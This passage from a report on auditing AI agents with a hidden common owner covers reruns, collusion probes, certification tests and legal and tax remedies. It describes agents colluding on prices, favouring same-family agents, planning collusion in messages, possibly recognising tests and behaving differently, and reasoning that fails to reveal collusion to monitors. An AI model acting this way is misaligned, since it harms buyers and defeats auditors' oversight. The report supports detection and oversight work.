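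*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten agents on one small model had a correlation of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4, and using 40 agents barely helped. Errors had a correlation of about 0.68 between agents on the same model and 0.40 between agents on different ones.

This formula measures how much information a group of agents provides, whereas the Herfindahl index measures how much of the market each owner controls. Ten companies that use the same model still have separate interests, and any of them can gain by outbidding the others, so the publisher needs to know how many owners are bidding. A buyer who asks ten agents to value a business and averages their answers needs to know how similar their errors are.

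## Examining the agents: instructions, messages and reruns

An auditor with access to the agents can read Marlow's instructions to them and their messages to each other. The auditor can also rerun the agents with one fact changed to find out what they would have charged. A cartel investigator can seize emails and question managers, but can't rerun a manager's past negotiation this way.

### Reading a program's strategy

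Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, builds a legal proposal on this difference. Economists define collusion by the strategies behind prices. Each firm keeps its price high because it expects rivals to reward it by doing the same, and to punish a price cut with cuts of their own. When people set prices, this strategy exists only in their heads, and market data alone often can't reveal it. Harrington thinks this justifies American courts' demand for evidence that firms communicated.

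Two firms that independently install learning software leave no such evidence, even if their programs settle on a collusive strategy. But the strategy is in the software, where an investigator can examine it. Harrington therefore proposed banning pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not the firms had agreed to anything. An investigator could prove a violation by reading the code, or by feeding the program market data and observing the prices it sets.

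Exact price matching is one candidate for the ban. A competing firm might answer a rival's 10% price rise with a 5% rise, but Harrington knew of no theory of competition in which it would copy the full 10%. The investigator could test for matching by changing only the rivals' prices in the data. A ban like this also gives courts a workable remedy, because a programmer can build the restriction into software, whereas a judge can hardly order a manager to ignore how rivals will react.

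Harrington conceded that reading the code would reveal little about programs based on deep learning, the technique behind language models. Testing a program by feeding it data also has problems, because nobody can try every possible market condition, and a program that keeps learning may have changed since it set the suspicious prices.

A language-model agent is in some ways easier to read than the programs Harrington had in mind. Its instructions are in ordinary language, and the software that gives it data and tools is ordinary code. Only the model's weights are unreadable. They usually stay fixed within a model version, so an auditor with the same version, instructions and memory can restore an agent to its state on the day of a sale. But the model's answers are partly random, so the auditor has to repeat each test many times.

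### What instructions and reasoning reveal

If Marlow's instructions to C include "look up D's bid and stay just below it", the auditor hardly needs statistics. That line would probably settle a dispute like the German bus tender, where the question was whether the link between two bidders influenced their bids. The auditor should also check which files and tools each agent can use, because C can't respond to D's bids if it can't see them. The auditor should get dated copies of earlier instructions too, since Marlow may have edited the current ones after the audit began.

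Innocent instructions prove much less. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a pricing game between two sellers, both using a small version of the DeepSeek-R1 model. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that maximised joint profit was about $1.93. The researchers ran 20 games of 300 rounds each for every set of instructions. The profit score uses Lee's scale, from 0 (competitive) to 1 (a perfect cartel).

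| Instructions to both sellers | Average price | Profit score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit by colluding | $1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit but avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | $2.07 | 0.01 |

Telling the sellers to avoid collusion did not lower their prices and probably raised them. Their profits fell only because they set prices too high to maximize profit, as Lee's GPT sellers did. An auditor who read those instructions would have been reassured, even though customers probably paid more. The instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so their failure here may be partly a weakness of small models.

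Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning can be an equally poor guide. The researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to make its pricing more or less competitive. The profit score ranged from 0.01 to 0.78, but a language model that read the sellers' reasoning put the average probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout. The researchers found no significant link between the alteration and the verdicts of a panel of seven models acting as judges.

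Because the researchers had tampered with the model, this result doesn't show how often an unaltered model's reasoning misleads. Explicit instructions to collude did leave traces in the reasoning. An auditor can therefore use written reasoning to find leads, but shouldn't clear an agent just because its reasoning sounds innocent.

### Rerunning a negotiation

The auditor can measure how A treats its sibling B by replaying a negotiation with one name changed. The auditor names B as the seller of document processing in one run and an unrelated seller in the other, keeping the job, the market prices and A's instructions the same.

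The seller's behaviour has to stay the same too, so a script could play the seller under both names. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, uses a similar set-up. A program decides the simulated counterpart's prices and whether it accepts an offer, and a language model only puts those decisions into words. Every agent faces the same cases with the same random seeds. The benchmark compares agents rather than names, but its method would suit an auditor.

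Suppose the auditor runs 200 such pairs, and A pays on average 4.8 credits more when the seller is called B. If the differences have a standard deviation of 3 credits, the standard error is 3/√200, or about 0.21. The 95% confidence interval is 4.8 ± 1.96 × 0.21, or about 4.4 to 5.2 credits.

In Marlow's case, that would account for nearly all of the 5-credit gap between B's price and the median price of unrelated sellers. Marlow couldn't then claim that A overpays everyone, because A paid the stranger less, or that A was paying for faster delivery, because both sellers offered the same terms.

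The narrow interval depends on having 200 separate negotiations. If the auditor instead replayed ten negotiations 20 times each, and every replay of a negotiation gave the same difference, the auditor would have only ten independent results. With the same standard deviation, the interval would widen to about 2.7 to 6.9.

Even with enough negotiations, the interval covers only chance variation, not the possibility that A recognises the test and behaves differently. An odd label can be enough to attract a model's attention. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models play a game about contributing to a shared pool and falsely told some of them that their opponent was the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on being told that it was playing "Claude Sonnet 4", and on how often the rules were repeated. The auditor should therefore put the new name exactly where the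 old one stood and leave everything else in its usual format.

A may still identify B after the name has changed. It might recognise B's payment address or the wording of B's offers, or find notes in its own memory about earlier deals. It would then treat the supposed stranger as B, and the measured difference would shrink towards zero. So a rerun that finds no difference doesn't clear Marlow unless the auditor has checked everything A can see for such clues.

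The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model since the sale. To check for a change, the auditor can first replay the original sale unaltered. If A paid B 14 credits and the copy pays about 14, the copy probably represents the original well. If the copy pays 9, either it differs from the original or the test has affected its behaviour.

The auditor also needs to know how much changing a name affects the price when no sibling is involved. Replacing one stranger's name with another's should make almost no difference. If it changes the price by 4 credits, A's extra 4.8 credits for B are weak evidence that A favors B.

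No published audit appears to have compared an agent's prices for siblings and strangers in this way. The closest experiment is about voting. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents chose a leader or voted members out. The agents ran on several families of models, and the researchers varied only what the agents were told about each other's family. They scored how closely the agents' alliances matched family, from 0 for no relation to 1 for an exact match.

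| What the agents saw | Choosing a leader | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|
| No family names | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The models formed alliances according to their labels, whether those were true names, false names or colours. Because the models stayed the same, the labels must have caused the split. Shuffling the sellers' names would give Marlow's auditor a similar test. A is responding to the name if it pays more to whichever seller is called B, but something else about B is responsible if A pays the real B more under any name.

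The experiment also shows why a difference in price does not prove that Marlow ordered it. These agents favoured their own family although nobody had told them to and they gained nothing by it. Long and Teplica found that labels could raise or lower contributions. When both players had instructions to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points fewer out of 10 if it was told it was playing itself. When both had instructions to be selfish, it contributed about 3 points more. After the researchers reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules, those differences shrank to about 0.5 and 0.1. An auditor should therefore try several wordings, and choose a stranger that runs on the same model as B in case A is responding to the model and not the owner.

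### When talk and action differ

Messages are the most obvious thing for an auditor to read, but agents don't always do what they discuss. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of agents with a common goal, such as dividing up software tasks or scheduling hospital patients. A formula scores the team's choices, so the researchers can calculate how far the team fell short of the best result. They call this shortfall regret, but it is based on the whole team's score rather than on one seller's profit, as regret is in a pricing audit.

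One test of whether a coalition gained at the others' expense compares how much more each agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the average shortfall for agents outside it minus the average for those inside. If outsiders each missed out on 6 points and coalition members on 2, the advantage is 4. Separately, GPT-5.4 reads the agents' messages and rates them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear collusion).

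In the main experiment, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They compared 19 models with and without the channel, using the same ten random seeds for each.

| Measure | Average change with a private channel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the messages | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

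The channel made the messages look more collusive, but didn't reliably help the pair at the others' expense. Even the change in messages is weak evidence of bad intent. On one of the rating scales, a 2 still means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". The private channel also gave the pair both secrecy and more room to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. In a follow-up with 50 seeds, GPT-4.1 mini gained an advantage, but they had picked that model because it already looked unusual.

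Some agents told to collude planned it in their messages but then chose actions that didn't help them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A pair of Kimi K2 agents did little better even when allowed to choose first, so they failed to take better options that were available. In the hospital task, coalitions succeeded more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies. An auditor with limited time might start with agents in similar positions.

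If C writes to D, "let's both keep our bids up", the auditor should compare the message with their bids before claiming that the publisher overpaid. But if Marlow had certified that its bidders did not consult each other, the message could breach that promise even if the bids never changed.

The coalition measure has limited use in a market. It requires the agents to share a goal, which competing sellers don't, although a customer could give C, D and several strangers a common goal by hiring them for one project. The auditor also has to know which agents belong to the coalition, so for siblings the measure depends on the earlier search for common owners.

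### What collusion probes detect

An auditor with deeper access can use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier studies reported that probes could identify colluding groups almost perfectly. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that these results depended heavily on how the researchers set up the tests.

In Mohsin and Rahman's main experiment, committees of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. Some agents have secret instructions to steer the committee towards the option the evidence does not support. Mohsin and Rahman measure detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen guilty case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

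Scoring the discussion after the vote can make a detector look better than it is. A rule that only looks for votes for the bad option reaches 0.990, but it detects nothing before the vote. An auditor would make the same mistake by testing a detector on bids whose outcome already reveals the answer.

Detectors can also flag agents that were told to collude but didn't. In earlier tests, every agent with instructions to collude was a colluder, so a detector could succeed just by detecting the instructions. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused. A published type of probe could not distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A detector that looks for unusual activations flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

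Their own best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the model's input. Some of that drop may have come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. To isolate the decision to collude, they trained another probe on agents that had all received the same invitation and chosen freely whether to join in. Its AUROC was 0.73 without the instructions. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent groups, it caught 45% of collusion attempts, compared with 86% for the probe that mostly detected instructions.

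The remaining pitfall is reading too much into the probe's large lead over monitors that read only public messages. That lead mostly reflects what the public messages left out. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the bad option in public before the vote, and the best reader of public positions that the researchers could build caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-positive rate. An auditor who can read Marlow's private messages has much more evidence.

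Such an auditor can also read the instructions, so a probe that detects them adds little. Probes may be more useful when an agent's goal came from its training. In a small test with ten scenarios, the researchers trained some agents to collude and gave them no instructions about it. The best probe distinguished these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its original threshold it also flagged 21% of groups with honestly trained agents and 28% of groups with unmodified ones, so an auditor would have to reset the threshold for each new setting.

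Probes need the model's activations, which companies that use a closed model through its provider usually can't supply. It is also unclear whether probes detect collusion that nobody asked for. On published examples of agents that had started colluding by themselves, the probe did no better than guessing. A simple classifier based on word counts reached 0.89 because those agents discussed their plans openly, so it makes sense to read the logs before trying a probe.

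### Certifying agents before they trade

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* concludes from its pricing experiments that neither an agent's instructions nor its reasoning can show that it will compete. It proposes that agents pass a behavioural test before they make market decisions, with the burden of proof on the firms that use them. The test uses Harrington's method of feeding in data and watching the prices, but before the agent is deployed rather than during an investigation.

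Examiners would keep the test questions off the public internet and replace them often. They would judge agents by their prices and profits, and would require prices near the competitive level as well as low profits. Each agent would face copies of itself and rivals known to compete or collude. The certificate would cover one fixed set of instructions and lapse if the owner changed them or trained the model further. An agent could still recognise the test and compete only there, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted more on the road.

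The paper defends holding software to a stricter standard than human managers, whom the law allows to follow each other's prices. It argues that the law tolerates this partly because people find it hard to keep prices high without communicating, and software may not have that difficulty. Its evidence for compulsory certification is weaker, because most of the experiments use one model with 7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, in a simulated market with two sellers. Lee's results ranged from near-competitive to near-cartel profits depending on the model, which is a good reason to test agents but not to presume that all of them collude.

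An ordinary certificate also wouldn't show whether C favors its sibling D, because C could compete hard against every rival in the test and still compete less hard against D. To catch that, the examiners would have to know which agents Marlow owns and test C against D twice, once with D under its own name and once with D under a stranger's.

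## From a warning sign to a finding

By this stage the auditor may have bids that move together, a shared funding source, a price above the range and a rerun in which A paid B extra. To make a finding against Marlow, the auditor has to prove that Marlow controlled the agents at the time and that their actions broke a rule or a promise. The second requirement depends on the harm.

| Harm | What the auditor must prove besides common control | What the auditor need not prove |
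|---|---|---|
| Value shifting between A and B | The price was outside the range strangers pay, after fair adjustments, and someone with a claim on only one agent lost money | That the agents communicated |
| Evading the computing cap | The agents' purchases from outsiders exceeded a limit that applies to each owner | That any price was unusual |
| False independence of C and D | Marlow broke a promise about how it would prepare the bids, or the tender required independent bids and the link influenced them | That the publisher paid more |

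Doubts about ownership weaken some findings more than others. If the auditor is 90% sure that A and B have the same owner, and separately 80% sure that A overpaid, the chance that both are true is only 72%. These doubts matter less to the finding that Marlow breached the cap, because any three of its four agents together would still have exceeded it. If each agent's link to Marlow is 90% certain and the possible errors are unrelated, the chance that at least three links are right is about 95%, so the auditor can be surer of the breach than of any one link.

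### How false matches pile up

Those 90% figures are hard to reach when searching a whole marketplace. A marketplace with 1,000 identities has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. Suppose 500 of those pairs share an owner. The bid-similarity test from the Ethereum study caught 95.8% of same-operator pairs and flagged 5.4% of the others. Suppose the auditor then checks each flagged pair for a common source of funds, and this check catches 60% of the same-owner pairs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

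| | Same owner | Different owners | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 500 | 499,000 | 0.1% |
| Similar bids | 479 | 26,946 | 1.7% |
| Similar bids and common funding | 287 | 135 | 68% |

The first test looks accurate, but pairs of agents with different owners outnumber pairs with the same owner by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false matches than true ones. The second check removes nearly all the false matches but misses 213 of the 500 pairs that share an owner.

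The 68% figure is correct only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes, and they may not. Two strangers who rent the same bidding agent from the same company could bid alike because of its default settings, and the company might also have set up and funded both their wallets. If the funding check wrongly flags 5% of stranger pairs with similar bids instead of 0.5%, about 1,350 false matches remain and only 18% of the final matches are right. In the worst case, every stranger pair that the funding check wrongly flags also has similar bids, and only about 10% of the final matches are right. To measure the overlap, the auditor should run both tests on agents whose owners it has verified as separate, and count how often both tests flag the same pair.

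Joining matches into groups compounds the errors. After the first test, each identity has about 54 false matches, so an auditor who reasoned that C matches D and D matches E, and that all three therefore belong to Marlow, could end up assigning nearly the whole marketplace to one owner. Each identity needs its own evidence linking it to Marlow.

Narrowing the search makes the bid test's flags much more reliable. Suppose the auditor looks only at tenders that drew a complaint, and in those tenders one pair of bidders in ten shares an owner. About two-thirds of the pairs flagged by the bid test alone would then share an owner. But if people complained because the bids looked alike, the complaint and the test rest partly on the same evidence, and the true figure is lower.

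### How sure the auditor has to be

Chassang and Ortner (2022), in *Regulating Collusion*, translate the American standards of proof into rough odds. The ordinary civil standard, "preponderance of evidence", requires guilt to be more likely than innocence, or odds of at least 1 to 1. "Clear and convincing" evidence requires about 2 to 1, and proof beyond reasonable doubt about 10 to 1. Judges differ on the exact levels. In theory, civil antitrust plaintiffs have to meet the first standard, but in practice they need something closer to the second.

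When two agents match on both tests, the odds that they share an owner are 287 to 135, or about 2.1 to 1. That barely meets the middle standard, and only on the question of ownership. The odds depend on how common hidden siblings are. If the marketplace had 100 sibling pairs instead of 500, a match on both tests would be right only 30% of the time. A marketplace that drives out most hidden siblings will therefore need stronger evidence against the few that remain.

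Statistics also tend to persuade courts less than documents do. Chassang and Ortner quote Rosch, who wrote for the US Federal Trade Commission in 2009. Rosch doubted that complex economic analysis had decided many, if any, appeals in the United States or Europe, and thought a party's own statements carried more weight.

Statistics are more useful for obtaining the documents. American plaintiffs have often used suspicious price data to persuade a court to hear a case, then looked for proof of an agreement during discovery, when each side must hand over its records. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court made this harder by ruling that parallel conduct alone is not enough to open a case. The Court was worried about the cost of frivolous suits in which plaintiffs use discovery to search for wrongdoing they have little reason to suspect.

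Chassang and Ortner think "safe" tests could address that worry. With enough data, a competitive firm is almost certain to pass a safe test, whatever its costs and market conditions. A firm fails only if no plausible assumptions about the market could explain its behaviour as competitive. They also cite work showing that safe tests do not give firms new reasons to form cartels, even when the cartels adapt to the tests.

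A safe test, like the regret audit, has to let some guilty sellers through because it allows for any costs they might plausibly have. Failing the test doesn't prove collusion either, since a seller might have misjudged its rivals or priced below cost to gain experience that would lower its costs later. Marlow is also free to have C hold back against D unless it has promised otherwise.

A marketplace can investigate without a judge's permission. Its terms of service could require a seller that fails a safe test to hand over its agents' instructions and messages. This is a fair use of statistical evidence, because an honest seller that fails loses some privacy and time but not its business.

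### When a buyer has to ask

In EU public procurement, a buyer who sees signs that related bidders may have coordinated must ask them about it. The leading case began in July 2015, when a waste-management centre in Šiauliai, Lithuania, invited bids to collect the city's rubbish. The *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona delivered on 22 November 2017*, advice to the EU's Court of Justice before it ruled, gives the facts. Two of the four bids came from subsidiaries of one company, Ecoservice, and the two subsidiaries had the same board of directors. One declared with its bid that it was bidding independently, and offered to list its affiliates on request. The other bid the lowest price, but the centre rejected its bid for failing one of the tender's conditions. That subsidiary did not contest the rejection at the time, and its sister company won the contract.

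An owner can profit from this pattern if its two bids are the lowest, because it can let the lower one drop out and win with the higher one. VSA Vilnius, which was part of a competing bid, sued. The centre replied that the link between the two companies was public knowledge and had not misled it.

Clyde & Co's *Are Related Tenderers "Stuffing The Ballot Box"?* (2018) summarises the Court's May 2018 judgment in *Ecoservice projektai*. Related bidders don't have to disclose their links unless the tender's terms require it. A buyer with evidence that casts doubt on the bids' independence must investigate and ask the bidders for more information. If the bids turn out not to be independent, the buyer must not award the contract to those bidders. Shared ownership alone is not enough to exclude bidders.

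A buyer can establish a breach without a confession. In a 2021 notice on collusion in public procurement, the European Commission quotes the Court's view that indirect signs can prove a breach if they are "objective and consistent" and the bidders have a chance to answer them.

Asking first protects owners whose agents really are separate. In a February 2018 judgment concerning Lloyd's of London, the Court of Justice held that automatically excluding related bidders goes further than is necessary to prevent collusion, according to De Bandt's *Functional approach of the Court of Justice with regard to multiple bidding*. A group may have internal rules that keep its companies' bids separate and confidential, as Loyens & Loeff's *No automatic exclusion* explains. But bidders that fail to show independence can lose the contract. A Bavarian court confirmed this in January 2023 when it applied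 the German bus ruling, according to Luther's *BayObLG implements the ECJ's landmark decision on parallel participation of bidders* (2023).

The publisher is a private buyer, so these rules don't bind it, but a marketplace could adopt them. The marketplace would ask every bidder to declare any other bidders that share its owner. If two bids looked coordinated, it would ask Marlow how it had prepared the bids before deciding anything.

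The European Commission suggests that related bidders might show that different people drew up their bids. That means little for agents that could both read the same folder, so Marlow should have to produce access records as well. The Commission's notice lists identical phrases and typing errors in two bids as warning signs, but agents with different owners might well produce the same phrase if they run on the same model. The same error in a customer's name would be stronger evidence of coordination. The Commission also warns that two electronic bids arriving within minutes of each other would hardly justify exclusion.

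The European Commission advises buyers to keep their suspicions confidential until they ask the bidder to explain, because colluders who learn of an investigation are likely to destroy evidence. Marlow could delete an agent's memory in seconds. The marketplace should copy the logs it holds before it contacts Marlow.

### Putting the burden on the owner

The best argument for making Marlow explain why B charged 14 credits a batch is that Marlow knows the reason and the auditor can only guess. Once the auditor has proved common ownership and a price well outside the range, it can reasonably presume that value shifted unless Marlow shows otherwise. Tax authorities may similarly presume that a badly wrong forecast for an intangible asset was unsound.

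The OECD describes a similar presumption, in which a tax authority sets a target price and the company may show that its own price was at arm's length. It insists that the presumption must not add to the company's burden. That condition would be easy to violate in an agent marketplace. If similar bids alone triggered the presumption, tens of thousands of pairs of strangers would have to prove that they don't share an owner, which is hard to do. The auditor should have to establish shared ownership before the presumption applies.

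An honest owner can rebut a presumption only if it kept records. The marketplace should therefore tell owners in advance which records to keep, such as dated copies of instructions, order and delivery times, and logs of which agent read which file. An owner that won't produce these records should not benefit from their absence. Under the EU rules, a buyer may exclude a bidder that withholds information the buyer needs for its checks.

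It may be better to settle the price of routine sales before any dispute. A "safe harbour" is a simple pricing rule that a company can choose to follow, and the tax authority then accepts the result with little or no further examination. The OECD advised against safe harbours in 1995 but now considers them appropriate in some cases, mainly for small companies and simple transactions. They save work for companies and tax authorities, and free auditors for riskier cases.

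Suppose the marketplace accepts any price from 8.5 to 9.5 credits for document processing between siblings. Marlow would have A pay 9.5, which is 0.5 above the median. Over 200 batches a month, this would move 100 credits from A to B, and the investor would lose 40. That is a tenth of what the investor lost at 14 credits, and probably less than an audit would cost. The marketplace would have to update the range often, or a fall in market prices would leave the accepted prices too high.

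The OECD also worries that companies will use a safe harbour only in years when it favours them. An authority can require them to give notice before using it, or to commit to it for several years. A safe harbour binds only the authority that adopts it. By the same logic, the marketplace's approval of 9.5 credits shouldn't stop the investor from suing under its own contract with Marlow.

Companies can also agree on their pricing with a tax authority before the transactions. The OECD calls this an advance pricing arrangement. Marlow and the investor could similarly agree that A will pay B the median price of that day's sales between strangers, plus a fixed amount for fast delivery. Software could apply the formula to every sale. The auditor would then only have to check that A followed it and that the "strangers" were not more of Marlow's identities.

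### Settling without a finding

If the evidence is suggestive but not strong, the marketplace may prefer a settlement. American regulators use consent orders, in which a company accepts court-enforced restrictions without admitting guilt. Chassang and Ortner note that these orders reduce the risk of an extreme verdict for both sides and allow remedies other than damages. Consent orders are also hard to undo. Meatpackers who had accepted an order to stop coordinating prices later asked the Supreme Court to cancel it, arguing that no conspiracy had existed. The Court refused in 1928 because the order had never depended on their guilt.

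A consent order may not change much, though. Firms that promise to stop communicating can keep their prices high if each already knows what the others will do. They also have a reason not to cut prices, because a sudden drop would suggest they had been colluding. Chassang and Ortner add that the chance of a mild settlement could make collusion more attractive, and they treat the effect of consent orders as an open question.

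An order forbidding C and D to exchange messages would be especially weak, because Marlow writes both agents' instructions. Requiring Marlow to label both bids as its own, or to enter only one, would be better. The marketplace can check either condition without reading any messages.

If Marlow wants to keep selling C and D as independent competitors, the order could impose what Chassang and Ortner call a pricing wrapper, a program that runs around the pricing agent and records its prices and profits. The wrapper occasionally tries other prices, and it overrides the agent's choice when the records show that a different price would earn that seller more. The marketplace doesn't have to understand or approve the agent inside. In the earlier pricing example, a wrapper on C that counted only C's profit would lower C's price from 55, and with a wrapper on D as well, both prices should settle near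 40.

The mathematics guarantees this only in the long run, and Chassang and Ortner say more work is needed to show how long it takes in realistic markets. The wrapper also accounts only for immediate profit, so it could stop a seller from charging less now to build a business.

### Remedies that reach the owner

Idowu and colleagues propose adapting human sanctions to AI agents by lowering their rewards or trust scores, restricting their tools, or excluding them from the market. They cite a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which pricing agents learned to collude, but colluded less as the researchers raised a penalty for charging more than the market average. Those agents learned from every reward, whereas an agent built on a fixed language model usually won't learn from a fine. A penalty for above-average prices would also punish an honest seller who charges more for a better product.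 When agents share an owner, the penalty has to fall on the owner, who writes their instructions and keeps the profit.

Making the finding against the owner also avoids a problem that Idowu and colleagues consider central, which is that it is hard to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion. If Marlow is responsible for both A and B, the auditor doesn't need to know which of them came up with the price of 14 credits.

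**Price adjustment** carries over well. B returns 1,000 credits to A, and the investor receives the 400 it lost. For the computing cap, the marketplace could deduct the excess from Marlow's future allowance. A misled publisher is harder to compensate because it can't know what a real third bidder would have charged. It could, however, cancel the award and invite new bids.

Adjustment alone gives Marlow no reason to stop, because Marlow keeps 400 credits when nobody notices and only returns them when somebody does. If the auditor catches one such month in four, the scheme stops being profitable only if Marlow expects to pay at least 1,600 credits when caught, four times its gain. American antitrust law triples damages, which would be enough here only if the auditor caught at least one month in three. Chassang and Ortner cite Lande's argument that triple damages are worth only about single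 damages, partly because cartels pay no interest on years of overcharges.

**A deposit** would ensure the money is there, since Marlow could otherwise empty B's account and close it. In this example, 1,600 credits would cover the repayment and the penalty. But the marketplace shouldn't seize deposits based on statistical matches. At 68% accuracy, nearly one in three forfeited deposits would involve agents that don't share an owner. Large deposits would also be hardest on small sellers.

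An owner can evade a suspension by copying the agent, changing it slightly and bringing it back under a new name, a problem Idowu and colleagues call identity fluidity. They describe three levels of exclusion: confining an agent to low-value deals, banning it temporarily and banning it permanently. None will work unless the exclusion covers the owner and the marketplace verifies who is behind each new account. Suspending an agent can also hurt the victim. If the marketplace suspended A, the investor would lose its 40% of A's profit, so it would be better to stop B from selling to A.

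An excluded owner should be able to return to the marketplace. EU rules cap the exclusion of a bidder suspected of collusion at three years unless a final judgment sets another period. The bidder can return sooner by compensating for the damage, cooperating with investigators and taking steps to prevent a repeat, which the European Commission calls "self-cleaning". For Marlow, those steps might include declaring every identity it holds and giving the marketplace permanent access to its agents' logs.

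**Leniency** is the cartel-enforcement method least suited to agents that share an owner. It breaks cartels by rewarding the first member to confess, as when the truck maker MAN reported a European cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents the same incentive, with immunity for the first to report. This could work for agents with different owners, but C and D have no reason to race to confess when Marlow would pay either one's fine. Marlow could also have C report a disposable agent that Marlow owns and collect the reward. Idowu and colleagues warn of similar abuses, such as agents that file false reports against competitors or take turns colluding and confessing.

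The people around Marlow do have separate interests. An employee who set up the accounts, a contractor who wrote D's instructions or the investor could come forward, and the marketplace could offer that person protection and a share of the penalty. The marketplace could also charge Marlow less if Marlow declared its hidden identities before an audit began.

The marketplace should also match its response to the strength of the evidence. Idowu and colleagues recommend more scrutiny after a weak signal, restrictions on communication after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high. Chassang and Ortner point to evidence that frequent, moderate penalties change behaviour more than rare, severe ones, and suggest that small penalties could require less proof, though they leave open whether this holds for companies. Similar bids would justify checking Marlow's funding, and if the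 funding matched too, that would justify demanding records. If the records proved a breach, prompt repayment with a modest penalty might deter Marlow more than a small chance of a ban years later.

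## What enforcement against profit shifting has achieved

Catching Marlow once does little good if its agents keep trading at distorted prices. Tax authorities have enforced the arm's-length principle for decades, so their record is the best available evidence on whether audits change what owners do. The results are mixed. The most detailed study of a national reform found that audits and paperwork increased greatly but profit shifting did not fall.

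### What Chile required

*The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022; results revised January 2026) studies Chile's adoption of the OECD's pricing rules in 2011. Only about 5,500 of Chile's roughly 300,000 incorporated companies are multinationals, but they pay over 60% of all corporate income tax. The tax rate, 17% in 2010 and 22.5% by 2015, wasn't especially high, but some countries charged much less. *Ballots & Taxes* (Vila-Belda Montalt, 2025) reports that multinationals in Chile declared lower profit rates than similar domestic companies, as they would if they were moving profit abroad.

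Under the reform law, which took effect in 2012, companies had to report every transaction with a foreign affiliate and the method they used to price it. They filed the first reports in 2013. They also had to justify their prices, whereas before, the tax authority had to show that a price was wrong. The authority set up a specialist unit in 2011, doubled its number of pricing experts and carried out an average of 54 pricing audits a year from 2012 to 2015, up from 7 in 2010.

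Chile rose from second-to-last place in 2010 to fourth in 2012 on an index of how strictly 30 countries police these prices. It also has little corruption and a capable civil service, so rules like these should have worked there if they work anywhere.

### Measuring shifting without knowing the right price

Bustos and colleagues had tax returns and customs records for 2007 to 2015, covering 2,755 multinationals and 11,333 domestic companies that did business abroad. Chilean tax forms list payments to foreign companies by country and purpose, and show whether the recipient is an affiliate.

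The researchers looked at how payments for royalties and services responded when the recipient's country changed its tax rate, without trying to work out what each royalty or service should have cost. A company might pay its affiliates more in a country that has just cut its taxes because it is doing more business there, but then its payments to unrelated parties in that country should rise too, and they did not. Over the whole period, when a country's tax rate was one percentage point lower, payments to affiliates there were 5.1% to 5.5% higher relative to payments to unrelated parties.

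Multinationals were therefore responding to tax, and the reform should have weakened that response. The table uses data up to 2013 and shows how much more companies paid affiliates than unrelated companies for each percentage point by which the other country's tax rate was lower.

| | Before the reform | Change after it |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties, services, interest and other payments | 4.9% | 1.3 points more |
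| Total spending on imported goods | 3.1% | 0.7 points more |
| Price per unit of imported goods | 3.3% | 0.05 points less |

None of the changes is statistically significant. For the first row, the 95% interval runs from an increase of 3.4 points to a decrease of 0.7 points. The reform may have reduced the response slightly, from 4.9% to 4.2%, but a large reduction is very unlikely.

The results for goods are less certain because customs records don't show which companies are affiliates. Bustos and colleagues had to infer this from forms that companies filed from 2012 onwards. The tax data also leave out payments received from abroad, so a Chilean company that charged its affiliates too little for a service would not show up in the first row. It would still have paid less tax in Chile, and the researchers checked tax payments separately.

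For that check, they compared multinationals with domestic companies that traded or made payments abroad. Multinationals are much larger, so the researchers divided each company's tax by its payroll, which gave almost the same average for both groups in 2010. They also adjusted for industry, sales and assets. To test the comparison, they looked at sales within Chile, which the reform should not have affected. These sales moved in parallel in the two groups.

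After Chile's reform, multinationals' tax payments changed by between −0.18% and +0.58% relative to domestic companies', depending on how many later years the researchers counted. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. By a separate estimate, profit shifting in 2015 cost Chile tax revenue equal to 20% of what multinationals paid, so even a 0.58% increase would have recovered only about 3% of the loss. The researchers also found no significant effect in any subgroup they tested, including companies with affiliates in tax havens.

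### How companies complied and kept shifting

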